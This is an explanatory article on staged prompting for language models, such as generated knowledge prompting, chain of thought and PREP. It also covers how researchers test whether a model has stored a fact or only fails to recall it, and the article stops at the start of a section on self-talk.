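# Staged prompting to draw out what a language model knows, and when its gains fail to carry over

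## What staged prompting is and what it is meant to reveal

Staged prompting is a way of questioning a large language model in two or more steps. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but a direct question does not always bring them out. In staged prompting, the user first has the model write something relevant to the question, such as a fact, and then asks for the answer with that text included in the prompt.

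*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about golf. A model called Unicorn had to judge whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Unicorn had additional training on true-or-false questions of this kind. From the statement alone, it put practically all of its probability on "yes". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the sentence "The player with the lowest score wins". With that sentence in front of the statement, Unicorn put practically all of its probability on "no", which is correct. The example shows that one relevant sentence can reverse an answer, but it leaves open whether Unicorn had the rule of golf stored.

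A more recent case involves only one model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash for the name of the tenth king of Nepal, and it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". Gemini also has a thinking mode, in which it writes intermediate text before answering without being prompted to. In that mode it listed the kings and reached the right name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then extracted the facts from the intermediate text, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and supplied the remaining facts along with the question, with thinking mode off. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but all the useful text came from the model that gave the answer, so the name was in its parameters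 even though the direct question had failed to retrieve it.

### Terms and the general scheme

A prompt is the text that a model receives as input. With a plain prompt, the model answers directly, without writing any intermediate text. A staged prompt is a sequence of two or more requests in which the model's earlier output becomes input to a later request. In the first stage, the model writes the intermediate text, and in the second, it uses that text to produce the answer. A knowledge statement is one sentence of relevant information that the model writes before answering, such as "The lowest score wins in golf."

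Liu and colleagues wrote the procedure down for multiple-choice questions. Let q be the question, A the set of answer options, and p(a | q) the probability that the model gives to option a after reading q. A plain prompt selects the most probable option:

â = argmax p(a | q), over all a in A

A staged prompt first has the model sample m statements from the text it might write in response to the question:

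K = {k₁, k₂, …, kₘ}, with each kᵢ sampled from p(k | q)

It then selects the option that is most probable given both the question and the statements:

â = argmax p(a | q, K), over all a in A

The formula doesn't specify whether K enters the second request whole or one statement at a time. It also allows a different model to handle each step, as in the golf example. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses the same two steps to describe a single model that reasons before it answers. The model first samples reasoning given the question, then samples an answer given both.

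A model can improve on its own answer with text that comes from the same parameters because nothing in how it works forces p(a | q) to equal the average of p(a | q, k) over all the statements k that it might write. If the two were always equal, sampling many statements and averaging the results would only reproduce the plain prompt's answer. But p(a | q) is the probability that the answer immediately follows the question, while p(a | q, k) is the probability that it follows after a statement has come in between, computed with that statement as extra input. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) stressed how little computation the plain format allows. If the first token of the reply (roughly, its first word) has to contain the verdict, the model gets a single pass through its network to reach it. The paper compared this to denying a person scratch paper.

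The first stage of a staged prompt can ask for facts, distinguishing descriptions or an explanation. Asking for facts suits questions where the model has stored the relevant information but fails to use it when it answers at once. Asking for distinguishing descriptions, which are features more likely under one answer option than under the others, helps when the options resemble each other. For example, tail shape is more useful than feather colour for telling a raven from a crow. Asking for an explanation has the model write out the steps that lead to an answer, which suits questions that are hard because they require combining pieces of information.

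A single prompt can also ask for intermediate text and an answer together. OpenAI's developer guide *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) gives an example based on the board game Clue. When asked directly whether Colonel Mustard was in the observatory with the candlestick, the model replied that there was not enough information. It answered correctly when the prompt told it to go through the clues one by one, combine the relevant ones and then choose. This step-by-step text is called a chain of thought. With separate stages, an experimenter can read the intermediate text, delete part of it or replace it before the second request. The test with the kings of Nepal depended on this.

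### Why this matters for evaluation

A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, depends on the prompt as well as the model, though evaluators usually treat it as a property of the model alone. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, showed this with BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. BERT's first choice to complete "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but changing "developed" to "created" made it Microsoft, which is correct. Over 41 types of fact, the standard hand-written prompts gave an accuracy of 31.1%. The best single replacement for each type raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6%. All of these were plain prompts, so rewording alone produced the gain. Jiang and colleagues concluded that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a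 model has stored.

Reynolds and McDonell found a larger effect in GPT-3's translation from French to English. In their reproduction of OpenAI's test on one version of the model, the original prompt without examples scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A simpler prompt, with little more than the names of the two languages and colons, scored 33.3, higher than the original format's 27.9 with ten solved examples. In many of the original failures, the model had continued with another French sentence or with blanks, as if completing a worksheet, instead of attempting a translation. Reynolds and McDonell examined only this task in detail, but here the low score clearly came from the prompt.

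*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies a piece of knowledge by whether the model can answer under different phrasings of the question. The knowledge is "prompt-agnostic" if the model gives the right answer a probability above a chosen threshold, set somewhere above one half, under every phrasing. It is "unanswerable" if the probability stays below the threshold under every phrasing, and "prompt-sensitive" in all other cases. Staged prompts are a tool for the prompt-sensitive cases because they extend the search from rewordings of the question to text that the model writes before answering. Nobody can try every phrasing, so in practice "unanswerable" means only that no one has yet found a prompt that works.

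A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. Jiang and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common answer for each type of fact, regardless of the individual case, would score 22.0% on their benchmark. The problem is worse on true-or-false questions, because any text that changes a wrong answer, relevant or not, produces the right one. The golf example alone is therefore weak evidence. A staged prompt's gain can be evidence about stored knowledge only if the prompt corrects more answers than it spoils over a large set of questions.

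### Early history

Staged prompting is older than the chat models that made it popular. In April 2020, *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, by Shwartz and colleagues, had language models ask and answer their own clarifying questions. The researchers wrote question openings for each task, and the model completed them with up to six more tokens, then generated ten answers to each question. Only the answers went into the final stage. The researchers assumed that some answers would be useless, because they had not trained the model to ask helpful questions or to answer them correctly.

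After GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, users worked out a more informal version in conversation with it. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson, who published a dialogue that led GPT-3 through a mathematical problem in steps, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who did much the same inside AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. A person had to guide every step of these dialogues, so the method was impractical for testing on thousands of questions.

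Reynolds and McDonell tried to get the model to work in stages without a person guiding it. They argued that a prompt mostly serves to locate a task the model has already learned in training, and that solved examples mainly indicate which known task to perform. The usual interpretation at the time was that the examples taught GPT-3 a new task on the spot. If the model has already learned to work through problems in steps, a short phrase should be enough to make it do so. They used openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", let the model write, and then inserted "Thus, the correct answer is" at the point where the model gave that phrase the highest probability. They showed worked examples but did not measure the method across benchmarks.

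Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of prompting in two stages in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The first stage gives the model the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and collects its response. The second stage gives the model the question, the cue and that response, followed by a phrase to draw out the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They used the same cue for all twelve datasets. They also repeated most of the comparisons with "The answer is" as the closing phrase throughout, instead of phrases adapted to each answer format. The table gives some of their results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

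| Accuracy (%) | Plain, adapted phrase | Two-stage, adapted phrase | Plain, uniform phrase | Two-stage, uniform phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| SingleEq (simple arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

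The gain on multi-step arithmetic was very large, and it appeared with both closing phrases. The wording of the cue mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" reached only 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" did slightly worse than no cue. Simple arithmetic improved little or not at all, as expected with few steps to write out.

The method brought no gain on commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, fell under both phrases. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts, the plain prompt scored 54.3% with the uniform phrase, and the staged prompt scored two points lower. With the other phrase, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what random guessing would score, so the plain prompt was most likely failing to produce a usable yes or no. The increase therefore probably came from fixing the answer format,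 not from the first stage.

Kojima and colleagues examined individual wrong answers and found that the intermediate text was often sensible. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and it chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had given with the plain prompt. Each step is plausible, but none gives a reason to prefer one option over the other. On another question, about getting in shape, the model chose three options at once. Kojima and colleagues also noted that earlier chain-of-thought experiments had found a gain on StrategyQA with a much larger model, so the null result may be partly due to model size.

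Even so, it was a reason to pay more attention to first stages that supply knowledge, which self-talk and the golf experiment had already begun to explore. A cue to think step by step doesn't specify what content the model should produce. If the obstacle is a missing fact, or a missing contrast between two plausible options, it makes sense to ask for that directly.

For models trained to reason, the pattern has since partly reversed. Ma and Hewitt added a step-by-step cue to the prompts of four such models, all of which already wrote out their reasoning by default. On two sets of factual questions, the cue raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though on one set only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell slightly for three of the models and rose only for GPT-5.2. Ma and Hewitt attribute the difference to training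 with rewards for correct mathematics, which had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics but had done less for recalling facts. When they suppressed the reasoning text, performance was 6.9% worse on average than with the default reasoning, so much of what a first stage used to add now comes from text that these models write unprompted.

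## Checking whether the model stores the knowledge but fails to recall it

A staged prompt adds no outside information, so it can help with a factual question only if the model has stored the answer or facts that imply it. Otherwise, the first stage will produce guesses, and the remedy is to put the missing fact into the prompt or use another model. A wrong answer to a plain prompt does not show which case applies, so the first step is to check whether the model has stored the knowledge.

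### Definitions of encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it stores but cannot access. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are private. Encoding means storing a fact in the model, and recall means being able to produce it when asked in varied ways.

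The researchers test encoding by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. One fact comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the completion task, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist", which doesn't include his name, and has to continue it. Another task gives the same text and then asks for the bassist's name, because a model trained for conversation may continue the text sensibly without stating the fact.

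The recall test consists of four questions, which the model answers without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, Paterson, whose name comes later in the article than the band's. Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like the article and the other is in everyday language.

The model answers every question several times. The grade of a question q is the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark as right or wrong:

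g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks in the original context. It knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without that context. Calderon and colleagues measure encoding only with thinking off, since a model that reasons before it answers might work out a fact it has not stored. They measure knowledge with thinking both off and on.

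Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing each task and the results were independent. It would encode 96% of the facts, since that takes at least one pass out of two, but know only 41%, since that takes four out of four. Real results on the same fact are correlated, which makes this part of the gap smaller. Even so, the share of facts that a model encodes but doesn't know overstates how often it will fail on any one question.

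### Knowledge profiles and the WikiProfile benchmark

Together, the tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four models on WikiProfile, the benchmark Calderon and colleagues built for this purpose. They used a chain-of-thought prompt instead of thinking mode for GPT-4.1 and Gemma3-27B.

| Profile | Definition | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B |
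|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 |

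WikiProfile holds 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two tasks with context, the four questions without it, and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to help discard facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, collecting eight responses per question, for a total of more than four million answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro also graded the answers. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample, so it matters little that a Google model graded other Google models.

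GPT-5 and Gemini-3, which were among the strongest models when the paper came out in February 2026, encode 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answer without thinking first, Gemini-3-Pro still fails to recall 25.9% of them and GPT-5 fails to recall 33.7%. In the Gemma3 family, growth from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Someone who works with a small model therefore has much more reason to suspect that a fact is missing.

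In models trained to reason, thinking mode recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. The encoding test is therefore worth running, because its result predicts whether intermediate text is likely to help. Chain-of-thought prompts recovered fewer of the encoded but not directly known facts, about a third for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for Gemma3-27B by the table's figures. On Gemma3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, they made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but made consistently right answers less common. Staged prompts resemble chain-of-thought prompts more than they resemble thinking mode, so the chain-of-thought figures are the safer guide.

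All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in training data. A model may have stored far less about a company's products or a specialised branch of medicine.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Models fail to recall rare facts more often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Earlier research mostly attributed poor results on rare facts to limited storage, but for the strongest models, at least on Wikipedia facts, most of the difficulty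 now lies in recall.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Thinking narrowed this gap from nine points to two. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and fail only to recall it, contrary to one explanation that they store it in one direction only. None of 104 comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasing showed a significant effect, in contrast to the older results with BERT.

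The conclusion about reverse questions depends heavily on multiple choice. In the Love and Money example, the reverse question mentions Friends Again, which is also one of the four options, so a model can rule it out from the question alone. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, give a more general reason for caution. They followed two OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions from training, and recorded when each of 230 facts became available in six formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in and multiple choice. If a model kept a single copy of each fact, a fact available in one format should also be available in any other format the model had already mastered. In the smaller model, the fact was not available in the other format by the expected point in 47.9% of the testable cases.

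Facts that a model first got right in formats where it has to produce the answer carried over to other formats at rates of 40 to 90%, excluding true-or-false checks. For facts it first got right in multiple choice and similar formats, the rates were 3 to 42%. Recognising an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce it. Passing the encoding test likewise shows only that the model can use the fact to complete a passage, and it may still fail to recall the fact when asked a question.

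### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer wrongly once and correctly on the next attempt. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it, for models that write computer programs. One generates n answers to a question, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. Then:

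pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices with no correct answer, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. A benchmark score is the average of this result over all questions.

Suppose a model gives 3 correct answers in 100 samples. Its pass@10 is

1 − C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.273

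or about 27%, although a single attempt succeeds only 3% of the time. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰, gives 26.3%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the proper formula also has conditions: the samples must be independent, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. If n equals k, the estimate for a question can only be 0 or 1.

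A high pass@k shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can pick it out, because the measure works as if someone who already had the solution chose the best of the k answers. One of Chen and colleagues' models wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. When they instead chose the program that the model gave the highest average log-probability, it worked for only 44.5% of the problems.

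Guessing also inflates the score. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure suits open questions with many possible answers. A score of zero is hard to interpret too, because if each sample has a 3% chance of being correct, all 100 samples will still be wrong about 5% of the time.

### Stored answers that sampling does not find

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that even extensive sampling misses. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Then they scored every candidate answer in several ways. External scores use the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it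 replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. They measured knowledge as the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher.

By this measure, the probe revealed more knowledge than any external score in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

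One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave "Volvo" about 1% and never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

This evidence is indirect. The probe is itself a trained classifier, although the researchers kept the test facts out of its training, and one mislabelled answer can decide whether a ranking counts as perfect. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden knowledge may be ordinary recall failure, which the right context would resolve. If so, changing the text before the answer is a better remedy than repeating the plain prompt.

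Training can also make such answers accessible. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of a model's own answers that earn a reward. They rewarded only correct final answers and instructed the models to write no intermediate text. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it at 29.5%. The average relative gain across three models and several benchmarks was about 27%, but accuracy hardly changed on SimpleQA, where the models started at only 4 to 5%.

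Since the training questions did not cover the tested facts, the training is unlikely to have supplied them. To trace the new correct answers, Yang and colleagues looked at 128 answers per question sampled before training. Of the questions the models first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in these samples, and 6 to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but at 256 samples the difference between the models before and after training was small. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from answers the models could already produce with low probability.

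Some repairs may still be better guesses, because answering one question correctly is not enough to count as knowing the fact in the WikiProfile sense. But given these results, 128 failures are not enough to conclude that a fact is missing. The results also show how much training alone can improve a model's answers to a plain prompt. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the untrained models much smaller, inconsistent gains.

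### A procedure for one's own task

The same tests work on a smaller scale. They require a model with thinking mode off and a sample of questions that have known answers and resemble the real task. Eight responses per question were enough for Calderon and colleagues to estimate, to within about half a percentage point, the share of facts that pass. Eight responses are less reliable for judging a single fact, because a model that is right 40% of the time will get more than half of them right about 17% of the time.

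**Completion in context.** In this test, the model continues a passage like those it probably saw in training, cut off just before the fact. For example, a passage testing whether the model can tell ravens from crows might describe the crow's fan-shaped tail and stop before giving the shape of the raven's. If the model succeeds in more than half of the attempts, it has probably stored the fact, but it may have inferred it from the passage. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model can continue with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. One check is to substitute an invented name of the same kind. If the answer stays the same, the model could have guessed it. Failure is ambiguous too, since the model may have continued with something else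 that is true. Asking for the fact directly after the passage helps to rule that out.

If the software lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, the cue can be much shorter. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. But the first token can give the answer away, since someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and were about equally probable beforehand, as "L" for London might be. The four models tested this way continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. The models evidently use some stored knowledge,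 but a correct answer to a single question after a cue is little evidence that the model knew that answer.

**Recognition among options.** The model picks from the right answer and three wrong ones of the same kind, with the order shuffled between attempts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a model that does no better probably lacks the fact. *LUMOS* (2026), which compares facts that were in a model's training data with facts that were not, found that models can often recognise rarely mentioned facts that they cannot reliably produce. A model can also score well by eliminating options that do not fit the question, so each wrong option should be plausible. Given Elhelo and colleagues' results, success on this test should count for less than success at completion.

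The next step is to ask for the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. If the model answers all of these questions correctly, its errors on the real task have a cause other than recall, such as difficulty combining facts. If it passed the completion test but fails here, it has a recall problem that a staged prompt might solve. A badly written reverse question can make it look as if the model has a recall problem when it doesn't. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many correct answers, so Calderon and colleagues' procedure adds the director's name. Leaving thinking mode on can cause the opposite error, because the model may infer an answer that it does not store.

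**Repeated sampling.** The final check is to run the plain prompt many times, perhaps 100, and calculate pass@k. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, should be high enough to produce varied answers. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100. A correct answer that appears three times may be a weakly recalled fact or a lucky guess. A guess is more likely if thirty wrong names appear equally often, while recall is more likely if the correct name appears more often than the other rare answers and still does when the question is rephrased.

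A staged prompt is most promising when the model completes the passage correctly but fails on the questions. If completion fails, recognition is near chance, and 100 samples contain no correct answer, the model probably does not store the fact. The first stage would then probably produce a false statement and the second would build on it, so supplying the fact is better. If the model recognizes the fact but cannot complete the passage, the result is inconclusive, and a small trial of the staged prompt is a reasonable next test.

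## Asking first for relevant facts

The simplest staged prompt for a recall problem asks for the relevant facts first. The main method of this kind is generated knowledge prompting, used in the golf example, which Liu and colleagues tested on four sets of commonsense questions. Other methods vary how the first stage asks for facts and how those facts are used afterwards.

### Generated knowledge prompting

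The first-stage prompt consists of a short instruction, such as "Generate some numerical facts about objects", five demonstrations and the new question. Each demonstration pairs a question with a knowledge statement, as an example for the model to imitate. Liu and colleagues assembled the demonstrations by hand for each task, though for two of the four tasks they took the statements from material supplied with the questions.

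In NumerSense, one of the tasks, the model fills in a missing number word, as in "penguins have ___ wings". The demonstration pairs this with "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." These sentences don't state how many wings a penguin has, but the answer follows from them by a simple deduction. Under Liu and colleagues' guideline, "Penguins have two wings" would be a poor demonstration because it states the answer. A model that imitated it would try to answer immediately, as it already does with a plain prompt. With the better demonstration, the model only has to produce a general fact, which it has probably seen more often in training, and then make the inference in the second stage.

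Liu and colleagues did not follow the guideline strictly, since another of their demonstrations pairs "there are ___ feet in a yard" with "A yard is three feet". They did run a relevant comparison, replacing the statements in the demonstrations with answers and having GPT-3 write 20 answers for the second stage to use. Statements worked better than answers on NumerSense (78.0% against 73.0%) and on QASC, a set of school science questions (58.3% against 52.5%), but answers worked better on CommonsenseQA (51.8% against 47.3%).

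For each new question, GPT-3 generated up to 20 statements of at most 64 tokens each, and the researchers discarded duplicates. In the second stage, another model received the question once with each statement placed before it and once with no statement, for up to 21 versions. It calculated the probability of every answer option in each version. The option with the highest probability in any single version became the final answer, so at most one statement determined the answer. Other rules for combining statements are possible.

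The table gives accuracy with and without statements. T5-11b is a Google model with 11 billion parameters. UnifiedQA and Unicorn are versions of it trained further on question answering, and the ones used here were also trained on the task itself.

| Questions | Answering model | Without statements (%) | With statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5-11b, untuned | 64.05 | 72.47 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5-11b, untuned | 39.89 | 47.26 |
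| QASC | T5-11b, untuned | 44.89 | 55.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 85.18 | 85.34 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 73.03 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 76.74 | 80.33 |

The statements raised the untuned model's accuracy by 7 to 10 points on every task. The fine-tuned models gained about three points on two tasks and almost nothing on CommonsenseQA, a difference of two questions out of 1,221. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions had already raised CommonsenseQA accuracy by 45 points, leaving less room for the statements to help.

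Liu and colleagues also replaced the statements with random sentences that GPT-3 wrote without seeing the question. The fine-tuned model scored 85.42% on CommonsenseQA with random sentences, slightly more than with the relevant statements, so its small gain on that task is no evidence that the facts helped. Untuned T5 gained about one point from random sentences on NumerSense and QASC, but on CommonsenseQA its accuracy fell from 39.89% to 21.79%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The untuned model's gains therefore depended on sentences related to the question, though some tasks needed more closely related sentences than others. On QASC, text that GPT-3 wrote simply to continue the question raised accuracy from 48.2% to 55.8% on the development set, three quarters of the gain from knowledge statements.

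### Whose knowledge produced the gain

As in the golf example, the figures in the table could reflect facts that the answering model had never stored, because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote the statements for the much smaller T5. GPT-3's own accuracy on NumerSense rose by 9.0 points when it used statements it had written itself. That result is more relevant to what a single model can recall because, as in the kings of Nepal example, nothing came from outside the model.

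Statements written by larger models helped more. When T5-11b answered NumerSense questions, statements from the largest GPT-3 added 10.5 points, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version added 5.0. Statements from the 1.3-billion and 0.4-billion-parameter versions brought no significant gain. Smaller answering models benefited more than larger ones, and the smallest T5 with GPT-3's statements did as well as the 3-billion-parameter T5 without them.

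On QASC, accuracy also rose with the number of statements until it levelled off at 20, and it fell when Liu and colleagues added more. They suggest that the additional statements were noisier. Under the rule for choosing the answer, a single misleading statement can outweigh all the others if it makes the answering model confident enough.

To find out what kind of statement helps, two language researchers rated up to 50 statements each from NumerSense and QASC. Each statement had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but the raters did not know which. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct. They rated 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer as helpful. Of those that had spoiled an answer, they rated 39% harmful, 21% helpful and 40% neutral. Of these harmful statements, 86% were false. Checking facts before the second stage would therefore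 remove many of them, but not the true or seemingly harmless statements that also misled T5.

### PREP and the use of a generic request

Writing demonstrations for every new task takes effort and some understanding of the task. *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) proposes a method called PREP that needs no demonstrations. The user first gives the model the question and asks it to "list specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question", without answering it or writing anything except the list. The user then opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the list as relevant facts, repeats the question and asks for an answer based on common sense and the information. The wording of the prompts hardly changes between subjects.

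Yu and colleagues developed the method on 100 questions about the materials of everyday objects. One question asks whether a doorstop or a contact lens is less likely to contain a material also found in a magnifying glass. They then tested it on 500 questions from each of three public datasets: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. The models were Phi-3 (14 billion parameters), Aya 23 (35 billion) and Command-R (35 billion). The table gives average accuracy across the three.

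| Prompt | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.67 | 76.93 | 72.73 | 86.67 |
| Chain of thought | 65.33 | 73.20 | 72.07 | 84.53 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 67.00 | 71.07 | 74.80 | 84.80 |
| Facts and answer in one reply | 65.67 | 73.40 | 74.73 | 86.00 |
| Two messages in one conversation | 59.67 | 74.53 | 74.53 | 83.07 |
| The same, with the list copied into the second message | 64.00 | 75.20 | 74.47 | 85.27 |
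| PREP (two separate conversations) | 67.67 | 77.67 | 76.33 | 88.33 |

(For PREP on StrategyQA, the table uses the average of the three models' individual scores. Yu and colleagues' own summary gives 76.44.)

PREP has the highest average in every column, but its lead is often narrow. Out of 300 answers from the three models on the shared-materials questions, PREP got 203 right, Plan-and-Solve 201, chain of thought 196 and the plain prompt 176. Plan-and-Solve is a variant of chain of thought that tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out. PREP's advantage over the plain prompt is substantial, but its leads of two and seven answers are too small to rank it above the other two methods. The average also hides that Phi-3 scored only 70% with PREP, compared with 78% with chain of thought.

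On the public datasets, PREP scored higher than the plain prompt by 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, 3.6 on StrategyQA and 1.7 on OpenBookQA, an average of two points. Yu and colleagues emphasise its lead of about four points over chain of thought, but chain of thought is a weak baseline here because it scored lower than the plain prompt on all three datasets. Each model's score has a standard error of one to two points, so many of the differences for single models could be due to chance.

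Most of the gain on StrategyQA came from Phi-3, which rose from 63.0% to 70.8%, while the other two models improved by about one and a half points each. Phi-3 gave no definite yes or no to 21 of the 500 questions with chain of thought, but to only eight with PREP. Some of PREP's lead over chain of thought on StrategyQA therefore comes from giving a definite answer more often, much as in Kojima and colleagues' results on the same dataset.

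Even when a model answers correctly after listing facts, the facts may have contributed little to the answer. For the magnifying glass question, Phi-3's list described magnifying glasses as plastic or glass, doorstops as rubber, metal, wood or stone, and contact lenses as usually plastic. Those facts suggest that the doorstop is less likely than the contact lens to share a material with a magnifying glass. But in the new conversation, Phi-3 relied on a later item about hydrogel and silicone and chose the contact lens, which Yu and colleagues count as correct.

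The first experiments used smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. No prompting method raised these models' accuracy on the shared-materials questions clearly above guessing, and supplying the relevant materials directly in the prompt barely helped. The models evidently could not draw the right conclusion even when given the facts, so asking for facts first was bound to fail.

### Self-talk and two-stage generative prompting

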